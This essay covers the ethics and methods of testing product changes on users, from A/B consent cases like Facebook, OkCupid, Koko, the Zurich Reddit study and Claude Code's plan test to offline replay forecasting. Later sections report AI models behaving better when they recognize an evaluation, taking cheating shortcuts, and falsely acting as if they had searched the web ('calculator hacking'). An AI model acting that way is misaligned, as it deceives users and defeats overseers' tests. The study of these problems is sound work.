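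Xu and colleagues found that almost everyone at LinkedIn believed an experiment would become significant if it ran long enough. More users do make a real effect easier to detect, but some of those significant results would have been luck. A team that checks the results every day and expands a change the first time the risk seems low is also more likely to expand a harmful one.

Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. In one standard design, a team that plans ten evenly spaced checks uses a significance level of roughly 1% at each, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The team can stop at any check that meets that threshold, but it needs a larger sample if none of the early checks does.

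Every day, LinkedIn's version compares the hypothesis that the risk of the next step is tolerable with the hypothesis that it is not. It scores each one by combining the data with the experimenter's prior expectation, and the two scores add up to 1. For a single metric, the system recommends ramping up when the score for "tolerable" passes 0.83 and blocks the step when the score for "not tolerable" passes 0.99. Otherwise, it waits for more data.

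These thresholds favor speed. They allow up to a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a risky step, but only a 1% chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable one. If neither score has passed its threshold after seven days, the system recommends ramping up anyway, so the chance of expanding a risky change can be higher than 20%. LinkedIn accepted this because it had other ways to identify bad experiments quickly. A developer worried about injuries that nobody will notice for weeks has no such backup, and so has reason to reverse the two thresholds and stop when the result is undecided.

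Xu and colleagues tried the system on data from 484 past experiments. With 5% of users, it recommended ramping up 58% of the experiments after one day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those decisions. Over the whole ramp, 71% of the experiments reached half of users, in about half the time they had originally taken. The system stopped the other 29%, though some of these may have been unexpectedly large improvements. All 484 had originally run at 50% for at least a week, so the worst failures were probably not among them. The replay therefore shows that the system is fast and consistent, but provides little evidence of how well it would catch a severe failure.

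### The moral case for testing

Michelle Meyer, of the American health system Geisinger, argues that a company releasing an untested change to everyone is also trying something on its users without knowing what it will do. The release exposes all of them instead of half, and without a control group, the company may never find out whether it hurt them. In 2015 Meyer named the tendency to overlook this the "A/B illusion." People condemn a test of two acceptable options even though they would have accepted either one for everybody.

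Her main example is Pearson, an education company whose software for mathematics and computer science had never offered students encouragement. Pearson randomly assigned schools to one of three versions, two with encouraging messages and one without. The press reported the experiment in 2018, and critics condemned it. Yet Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that nobody seems to have objected to the old software, and few people would have minded if Pearson had simply added messages for everyone. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company following its instincts might well have given every student the worse version.

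The argument applies only when both versions are acceptable and nobody has good reason to think one is worse. Meyer and colleagues add that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. They object that people demand consent for an experiment but forget to demand it when a policy is released to everyone.

The argument also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it was going to release the change regardless, testing first exposes fewer people and may spare the rest. But when experiments are easy to run, they also encourage a company to try ideas it would never have dared to release to everyone. A firm that runs 10,000 tests a year exposes its users to many changes that would otherwise have stayed in the backlog.

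### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer and colleagues tried to show that the illusion is real in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first study, people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on the doctors' badges, others that he puts it on posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means very appropriate, participants rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

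Similar gaps appeared for genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans and several other subjects, but not for a basic income. Education and scientific literacy made almost no difference, and clinicians reacted much as laypeople did. In the four studies where the researchers classified people's reasons, 18% of those judging an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those judging a single policy made that complaint, although the policy was also imposed without consent. Almost a quarter of those judging an experiment complained of "playing with lives", treating people as guinea pigs or the like, compared with one of the 791 people judging a single policy.

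Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30% of diners cannot have milk and a different 30% cannot have peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, even if none of them dislikes experiments. Meyer's figures for retirement plans fit this pattern closely, with 19% of people objecting to each plan on its own and 37% objecting to the test.

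The critics therefore wanted to compare the experiment with each person's less-liked policy. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so the critics paired ratings from different people. They used a new survey of 99 people to estimate how closely one person's ratings of the two policies would agree. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the aversion disappeared, with the less-liked policy averaging 3.44 and the experiment 3.48.

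They objected for other reasons to the remaining two scenarios, the hospital checklist and a doctor choosing between blood-pressure drugs. Only the people who read about the checklist experiment learned that the director had two potentially lifesaving methods and was withholding one from some patients. Likewise, only the experimenting doctor seemed unsure how to treat his patients, and he might have been breaking the law.

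Meyer's team answered with new data. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, showed 1,955 people both policies and the experiment together, so that they could use the critics' own standard. The average ratings were:

| Scenario | Each person's less-liked policy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 |
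| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 |

The experiment scored lower in four of the five scenarios. The critics had already warned that showing people every option would not fix the faults they saw in the hospital and drug scenarios. The results for genetic testing and retirement plans are harder to dismiss, because the critics' reanalysis had found no aversion there. Still, across the five scenarios, 44% of people ranked the experiment as the worst option and 37% ranked it as the best. Only 24% objected to the experiment while accepting both policies, which is the strict form of the illusion.

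In 2023 Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and ran six variations on it. They found the aversion again in the exact repetition, but concluded from the variations that it was neither general nor robust. "If general experiment aversion really existed, we'd have a problem," Mitkidis said in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*.

In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the variations had changed too many things at once. Participants judged several hospitals on six measures each, instead of one doctor's decision on one measure, and long descriptions might have made them inattentive. Some of the six measures did show an aversion. Mazar's team continued the dispute in *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), where they discussed what it means for a phenomenon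 to generalize.

The aversion therefore seems to be real in some settings, but it depends heavily on what people are judging and how the researchers describe it. The two sides give companies different advice. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend leaving objectionable versions out of the test. They argue that the notorious corporate experiments offended people because of what the companies did to users. The dating site OkCupid, for example, lied to customers about how well they matched. Heck and colleagues suggest explaining that the alternative to a test is often "a shot in the dark", based on the opinion of the highest-paid person in the room. A company can only explain this to its users if it is willing to tell them about the experiment.

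## The case for asking users first

People who start from research ethics hold that nobody should use a person to gain knowledge unless that person has agreed, so explaining the experiment is not enough. A company is ordinarily supposed to give customers the best version it has, but in a live experiment it gives some of them a version it chose partly for what it will learn. The knowledge benefits the company and its future users, while the people in the treatment arm bear the risk.

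A company should ask a user before experimenting on her because she knows things about herself that it doesn't, for instance that she has just lost her job or that a wrong answer this week would do her serious harm. A risk she knowingly accepts is also morally different from one that a stranger accepts for her, even if the odds are the same.

The case for asking users first is strongest when the treatment may affect their mood, beliefs or livelihood. Users can see that a page is slow and go elsewhere, but they may not notice a shift in their mood or opinions, because the treatment acts on the judgment they would need to object. A programmer whose assistant has gotten worse without his knowledge may blame himself and miss a deadline.

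### Forms of consent

Opt-in experiments include only users who agree to take part, while opt-out experiments include everyone who doesn't refuse. Opting out is a real choice only if users know about the experiment and can find the setting. A general notice is a passage about research or product improvement in the terms of service, which users accept once, often years earlier, without learning anything about a particular test. Telling people afterwards, which psychologists call debriefing, can correct a false belief, but by then nobody can refuse to take part.

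Only opt-in amounts to informed consent, and only if the request describes the change and its risks. Among the alternatives, an opt-out with a specific notice comes closest. The default matters a great deal because most people leave settings alone, as Claude Code's users did when Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort. If 5% of a million users respond to either kind of request, opt-in yields 50,000 participants and opt-out yields 950,000. Many of the users who don't opt out will not have read the notice, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree.

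### Terms of service as consent

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people drawn from everyone who viewed the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who are not talking to each other. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. Each post of the type being reduced had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given view of the feed, depending on the reader's user ID, but it stayed on the friend's own page.

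Each treatment group had its own control group, whose members lost posts at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained positive words, the right comparison for someone who lost 10% of positive posts was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts.

About 155,000 people in each arm posted something that week. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about 1 fewer positive word per thousand than their controls and 0.4 more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. Both groups also wrote less than their controls, by about 3% for those who saw fewer positive posts. These average differences are tiny and measure word use rather than mood, so a few people who were already depressed could still have had a much worse week.

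None of the users knew about the experiment. The researchers claimed "informed consent for this research" because everyone had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy on opening an account, and they argued that the study complied with the policy because only software had read the posts. But the experiment also changed what users read, and permission to analyze their posts doesn't cover that. Hunter (2014), in *Consent and ethics in Facebook's emotional manipulation study*, observed that the company's representatives at first treated the anger as a question of data privacy, which they believed they had handled well.

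*Emotional Contagion*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, lists the two main complaints about Facebook's study: participants had given no consent beyond the terms of service, and nobody outside had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board did not need to oversee the study, which Facebook had run for internal purposes.

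In July 2014, the journal issued a rare public warning about a paper it had just published. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most research on people. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the American rules for such research, and he defended the decision to publish. But he called it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected either principle.

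### Telling people afterwards

That same month, the dating site OkCupid announced that it experimented on its users too. Its co-founder wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that "if you use the Internet, you're the subject of hundreds of experiments" (Rudder, 2014).

OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage, which is supposed to predict how well they will get on. Rudder wondered whether the percentage worked only because people believed in it. To test this, the company displayed 90% to pairs whose true score was 30%. It also told well-matched pairs that they were bad for each other. People sent more first messages to the falsely recommended partners and were more likely to exchange four messages with them, which was the site's threshold for a real conversation. Pairs who were well matched and told so were the most likely to reach four messages.

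Rudder didn't say how many people took part. Prisco (2014) called them a "small sample" in *OkCupid Experimented on Users, Then Blogged About It*, but Rudder used that phrase for a different test, in which the site hid the text of people's profiles.

After the experiment, OkCupid told the users their correct percentages. This corrected the false belief but could not undo what people had done because of it. Someone who saw a low percentage for a good match may never have written to that person, who may since have moved on. One user complained in a comment on Rudder's post that she had turned down many men because of the percentages, though she had no way of knowing whether any of the percentages were false.

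Fortune (2014) objected that OkCupid had promised to find people their most compatible partners and had then done the opposite. A general agreement to product testing would hardly cover this, because OkCupid stated a number it believed to be wrong, which goes beyond rearranging or omitting information. The company had made a more drastic change in January 2013, when it removed every photo from the site for seven hours to promote an app. Activity fell sharply that day, but users could see the change and come back later.

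### A label on the message

Koko is a free service on which people in distress ask other users for support. In October 2022, it let the helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject them. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 AI-assisted messages. Recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times halved to under a minute. Koko still ended the test after a few days because the replies "felt kind of sterile."

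Rob Morris, another Koko co-founder, described the test on Twitter in January 2023. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him as writing that the approach failed "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had concealed the AI. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the service had not told people first.

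Morris answered that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined and that each message included the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot." New Scientist added his clarification to its 2023 report, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot*. The medical ethicist Arthur Caplan still found it somewhat unclear whether clients had known or agreed, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*.

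If Morris is right, Koko's users knew far more than Facebook's or OkCupid's. The label came with the message, though, so a person who wanted only human help could ignore the reply but not decline it beforehand. The label also omitted any mention of an experiment or its risks. No review board had looked at the plan. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that people who seek such support are vulnerable, and that anyone trying an unproven tool on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing.

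### When disclosure would ruin the study

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). 404 Media reported more than a thousand comments in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

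The researchers read every comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. But they falsely told the AI that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," according to iAfrica. In a draft of the results, they reported that people marked their view as changed three to six times as often in response to AI comments as to human ones.

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the study only in March 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* recounts that the moderators complained to the university and asked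 for disciplinary action, a public apology and a block on publication.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said that blocking publication was outside its remit and that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal. The reaction was much harsher after the moderators informed the forum on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias have no doubt that the study was unethical, but they want more experiments that are conducted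 openly.

People on this forum do ask for opposing arguments, as the researchers pointed out, but they expect those arguments to come from people. An account of surviving rape persuades readers in a debate because they believe someone lived through it, so inventing one amounts to fabricating evidence. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask beforehand, and listed earlier studies.

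### Paying customers and shortened plans

In Claude Code's plan mode, the assistant outlines its approach before writing code. In March 2026, a developer building a tool to display these plans looked inside the program and found an A/B test. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* describes four versions, called null, trim, cut and cap, each cutting more from the plan than the last. The strictest, cap, limited a plan to 40 lines, banned sections on context and background, removed paragraphs of prose and instructed the model to "delete prose, not file paths."

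Anthropic had not told the subscribers, who paid $200 a month for the Max plan, about the test. The developer objected publicly. The engineer who ran the test replied, explained his hypothesis and said he had ended the test.

Nobody has shown that the shorter plans hurt anyone, and some people may prefer them. But reviewing a plan lets users catch mistakes before the assistant acts on it, and they might need the missing background to do that. A subscriber who got unusually thin plans would probably blame his own instructions and waste time rewriting them. He probably wouldn't complain about an experiment, because few customers search a program's files for evidence of one.

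Anthropic has since documented several ways to opt out. Claude Code turns some features on through feature flags, which are settings that the program fetches from Anthropic's servers. Setting the variable DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK, named after the platform that managed the plan-mode test, makes the program use its built-in defaults instead. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a switch with a clearer name, CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS, that also stops the program from fetching the flags.

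Opting out this way also disables ordinary features, because the same flags control them as well as experiments. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists what a user loses, including remote control of a session, messages to sessions on other machines and the advisor tool. A user must also know that the switch exists. Even then, the switch cannot protect anyone from a change to the model itself.

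A narrower setting avoids most of these drawbacks. Anthropic says users can require Claude Code's full system prompt "even where an experiment or server configuration would otherwise select the shorter one." Customers who read this also learn that an experiment may determine which instructions the model receives.

### A hidden safeguard

Anthropic met a similar objection in June 2026, though it was not running an experiment. It had made its new model, Claude Fable 5, give weaker answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document, describing the intervention as "not visible to the user." When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, by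 contrast, the system visibly switched the user to a less powerful model.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics, including AI safety experts who usually side with the company, attacked the policy within hours of the release. A day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the system.

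A safeguard cannot depend on the consent of the people it is meant to stop, so the argument against using people to gain knowledge does not apply here, but the objection to secrecy still does. A researcher whose request was wrongly flagged could have based work on a deliberately weakened answer, just as a subscriber in the plan-mode test could have relied on a shortened plan. A visible refusal or model switch lets either of them look for help elsewhere. By November 2026, Anthropic also offered an "Ask each time" setting for switching models when the system flags a message.

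### Does asking spoil the result?

Companies object that volunteers are unusual people. A developer can randomize among volunteers, so the comparison between the arms remains fair, but the result describes only them. If a share p of users volunteers, the effect on everyone is

effect on all = p × effect on volunteers + (1 − p) × effect on the rest.

Suppose that 10% of users volunteer, mostly enthusiasts, and that a new version raises the share who return by 2 percentage points among volunteers but lowers it by 1 point among everyone else. Across all users, the share falls by 0.7 points (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7), but a test on volunteers alone would show a gain and lead the company to choose the new version. Reweighting the volunteers by age or amount of use helps only if the company has recorded whatever makes them different.

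Opt-out distorts the result much less than opt-in. If 5% of users opt out and the remaining 95% gain half a point, those who left would have to lose 9.5 points on average to cancel the gain. This makes opt-out attractive for a harmless change, but it is weakest as a form of consent when many people have missed the notice.

Asking users to opt in also limits the size of a test. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points in the earlier example required about 34,000 people across both arms. If 5% of those invited agree, the company must invite 680,000. Detecting a doubling of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 required about 470,000 people, so the company would have to invite 9.4 million. The largest chatbot companies could invite that many, but a small one could not.

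Knowing about an experiment may change how people behave. A developer can reduce this problem by giving everyone in both arms the same notice, such as that plans may vary in length over the next month and that either version may be less useful. People may then look harder for faults, but they will do so in both arms, and the comparison is still valid as long as they can't tell which arm they are in. A 40-line limit would be fairly easy to spot, but the developer could still measure whether the code works, which depends less on expectations than a satisfaction rating does.

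The Zurich study is the hard case because the deception was part of the treatment. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested using an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, which is to ask people to approve a type of secret in advance without revealing the particular one. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would tolerate some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader expected the forum to say no, but added that an expected refusal is never a good reason for not asking. This seems right, because if researchers could skip consent whenever people would refuse, the requirement would protect only people who have no objection.

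### When one version is probably worse

Meyer argues that testing a change is better than releasing it untested. This argument applies only if the company might really have released the change untested and had no good reason to expect one version to be worse than the other.

Koko fits the argument best. It was testing a feature it might have given to everybody, the replies might have been better or worse, and the test contributed to its decision to stop. OkCupid fits the argument badly. Its scores predicted successful conversations by its own internal measures, so it expected pairs with false scores to be worse off. It also had no plan to show everyone false scores, so without the test nobody would have seen one. The Zurich researchers also had no product to release, and without their experiment the forum would have had a thousand fewer fake comments.

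Facebook's experiment lies somewhere in between. The company constantly adjusts which posts it shows, and Kramer and colleagues presented their study as part of that work, testing whether emotional posts are more engaging. But Facebook was unlikely to release a feed that hid up to 90% of friends' happy posts, and the researchers hypothesized that it would make people less positive.

The shortened plans may not harm someone fixing a small bug, but they may leave out an explanation that someone responsible for a bank's software needs. A company that cannot tell these users apart could let them choose whether to take part.

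Even where neither version is known to be worse, the argument only justifies testing a change instead of releasing it untested. It doesn't justify keeping the test secret. For that, a company needs a separate reason, such as a bias it can't avoid if users know about the test, and that reason is weaker when the treatment could make someone lose money or sleep.

### People who may be unable to agree

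Consent requires that a person understand the request and be free to refuse it. Someone in a crisis may meet neither condition. If a screen asks her to join an experiment before she can talk to anyone, she will probably press whatever button brings help soonest. She must therefore get the same help just as quickly if she refuses. Even then, her agreement means little if she is too upset to weigh the risks.

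Asking first is also harder when users are children. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* notes that Koko often serves young people. Medical researchers usually ask both the child and the parents for permission. But a teenager who writes to a support service may be hiding the problem from his parents, and asking for their permission would expose him.

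A company often can't know in advance which users are vulnerable, and a user's vulnerability can change. A man who joined a pool of testers in January may be suicidal in March. His earlier agreement should not keep him in the treatment arm, so the company needs a rule that returns him to the established version when a conversation shows signs of crisis.

The analyst must still count a flagged user in the arm to which the software assigned him. For example, the system might flag 20 of 10,000 people in the control arm and 60 of 10,000 in the treatment arm. If the company deletes these users from the data, people in both arms may look equally well, and the results will omit the 40 extra cases of harm, which may be the test's most important finding.

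### Workable arrangements

With a standing opt-in pool, developers don't have to ask users about every small change. Members agree once to a described range of experiments, such as changes to tone or answer length, and can leave at any time. Developers need to ask again before testing a change outside that range. OpenAI's "alpha" phase uses willing testers in a similar way.

Anthropic runs a standing program in which customers agree to supply data for training. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that an administrator can join on behalf of a whole organization, so an individual programmer may not have agreed. The company is more careful with single transcripts. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the session, offering the answers "Yes", "No" and "Don't ask again." It uploads nothing unless the user answers "Yes". A similar question would have worked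 before the plan-mode test, but Anthropic asked for permission only to read a conversation, not to change one.

Visible labels suit changes that people can judge for themselves. For example, researchers could put a label above a plan identifying it as a shorter trial version, with a button to restore the usual one. The analyst would still count users who press the button in their original arm, as with users in crisis. The number who press it is also useful evidence.

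Version pinning lets users stay on a version they know. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default, so a classifier checks the assistant's actions and users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic did not change the setting for anyone who had pinned a default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the starting date, and the feature stayed opt-in for large organizations while their administrators reviewed it. But on November 9, Anthropic moved individual subscribers who had saved Claude Fable 5.1 as their model to the newer Fable 5.2, though they could switch back with a command. A pin protects users only if it lasts until they remove it, or at least until the company has warned them that the old version is ending.

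Asking first does not suit users who cannot give meaningful consent. The cautious rule is to exclude known minors, services for people in crisis, and conversations that already show signs of distress, and to do so before assignment so that the arms stay comparable. The drawback is that a version can pass every test on healthy adults and still be untested on frightened teenagers when it is released to them. The company has to find out how the version will respond to such users without experimenting on them.

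## The case for learning without exposing ordinary users

A company should not experiment on frightened teenagers, but it can write the messages they might send and read how the new version replies. People who think live tests should come last want developers to start this way with every change.

Staff can recognize many of a chatbot's worst failures by reading its replies, even if they can't predict how people will react to a web page. Anyone can see that a reply encouraging a suicidal man to kill himself is bad, without measuring its effect on users. A developer can run a candidate model on a thousand messages about suicide, read the replies and discard the model if they are harmful, all without hurting anyone. In a live test, the developer would have to wait for a thousand people to write such messages. But the replies don't show what people do after reading them, so the developer also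 needs evidence about how people respond.

### Experiments hidden in existing logs

Companies can get some evidence from old conversations without exposing anyone to a new version, but comparisons within those conversations can mislead. Suppose a company wants to know whether refusing a request drives users away. People often stop writing after a refusal, but they may have made the kind of request that people make once and then leave. An A/B test would separate the two explanations, but the company would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose.

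Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness. Among people who typed nearly the same thing, who got a refusal was largely random, much like assignment in an A/B test.

Let T be 1 if the model's first response is a refusal and 0 if it is not. Let Y(1) be 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and Y(0) be 1 if the user would send one after an answer. We only ever see one of the two. The estimand, the quantity Kireyev wants to estimate, is

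τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

which is the average effect of a refusal on the chance of continuing, among the conversations the model did refuse. He limits the analysis to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool rates as at least slightly risky, since models seldom refuse anything else.

Suppose 200 people send almost the same request and the model refuses 80 of them. If 44 of the 80 carry on (55%), compared with 78 of the other 120 (65%), refusal lowers the share who carry on by 10 percentage points. For a second, riskier request, the model refuses 320 people and the drop is 5 points. Weighting each request by its number of refusals gives an average drop of (80 × 10 + 320 × 5) / 400, or 6 points.

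Kireyev finds similar prompts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. Matching discards conversations whose prompts have no close match, so his main estimate uses every conversation instead. For each one, he predicts from the prompt how likely the model was to refuse, and how likely the user was to continue if the model refused and if it didn't. With enough data, the estimate is about right if at least one of the two predictions is accurate.

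The method assumes that the embedding and the risk score capture everything that affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. A jailbreak, a prompt worded to trick the model into answering, could break this assumption if the model reacts to a trick that the embedding misses, because people who try tricks may also be more persistent. In six of the 13 groups with enough data, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. Kireyev also treats conversations as independent and all refusals as the same treatment, however the model words them.

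Every prompt must also have some chance of being refused and some chance of being answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them a refusal was almost certain, which left too little random variation to study. Kireyev points out that the strictest models, which a company may most want to examine, can be the hardest to measure.

He applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appeared in more than one sample, so there were 19 groups, of which 13 were usable. In seven of those 13, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued. The drop ranged from 2.9 points for one sample of GPT-4o users to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4. In the other six, he could not distinguish the effect from zero, though refusals may still have reduced continuation in some of them. For GPT-4o mini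 on risky prompts, the interval ran from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8.

The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar cases.

One estimate pointed the other way, with GPT-3.5 Turbo users in the riskier sample seeming 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the interval was very wide. Of the messages they sent next, 41% were empty, which made the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. So "continuing" often meant trying to get around the refusal. A user who leaves after a refusal may also have dropped a harmful plan, which the company should welcome.

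GPT-4o's refusals caused a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the riskier sample, so a company can't assume another product's figure applies to its own. It can measure its own cheaply, since labeling the refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. Kireyev thinks the same design would work for other features of responses that vary by chance, such as length or hedging. The design can't evaluate a personality that no deployed model has had, because the logs contain no examples of it. He still prefers an A/B test, where one is possible, for measuring the effect on all users.

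### Replaying past conversations

The developer has to run the new model to study its new behavior. In a replay, the developer cuts off a stored conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response, which no user sees. Another model then checks the response for misbehavior. The developer uses the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

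Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked such forecasts against what OpenAI's models went on to do. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the live results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They measured error as a ratio,

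max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast),

so that a forecast three times too high counts the same as one three times too low.

When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Where the two methods could be compared, replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

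A forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than that forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no more accurate on average, because many rates had barely moved. Replay did better where rates had moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. It came closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum in its web browser and then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. An error that large on a dangerous behavior could lead to a bad release decision. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that without these differences, the largest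 error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that an automated search of replayed responses would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, reached users.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased agent real files and accounts could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the results of each action, using the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, records of similar actions and read-only access to some services. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

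People outside OpenAI can attempt a rougher version. When the researchers used WildChat instead of the company's private data, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

A replay also stops after one response. If the candidate model tells a user to resign, nobody learns whether the user would have resigned or what the model would have said the next day. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns. But they were forecasting the model's misbehavior rather than harm to users, which may build up over weeks of replies that each look acceptable.

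### Models that recognize a test

An offline result is of little use if the model behaves differently when tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often remark that they are in an evaluation and guess at its purpose.

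Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it "very tentative."

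At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose or a false one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may be consistent with peralice's finding, since peralice's line included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark.

All six of the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable live use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was about. A developer therefore can't correct for the gap by assuming that models behave best in tests and will do somewhat worse in live use.

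The best available answer is to replay real conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of ordinary evaluation as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labeled only 5.4% of live conversations as tests. On this and two other measures of test recognition, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates.

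That is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 is older than the models in peralice's test, and a newer model might detect smaller flaws in a replay. Replay also can't cover dangerous situations that no user has yet been in, so developers still need to invent scenarios for those. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior.

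### Simulated users

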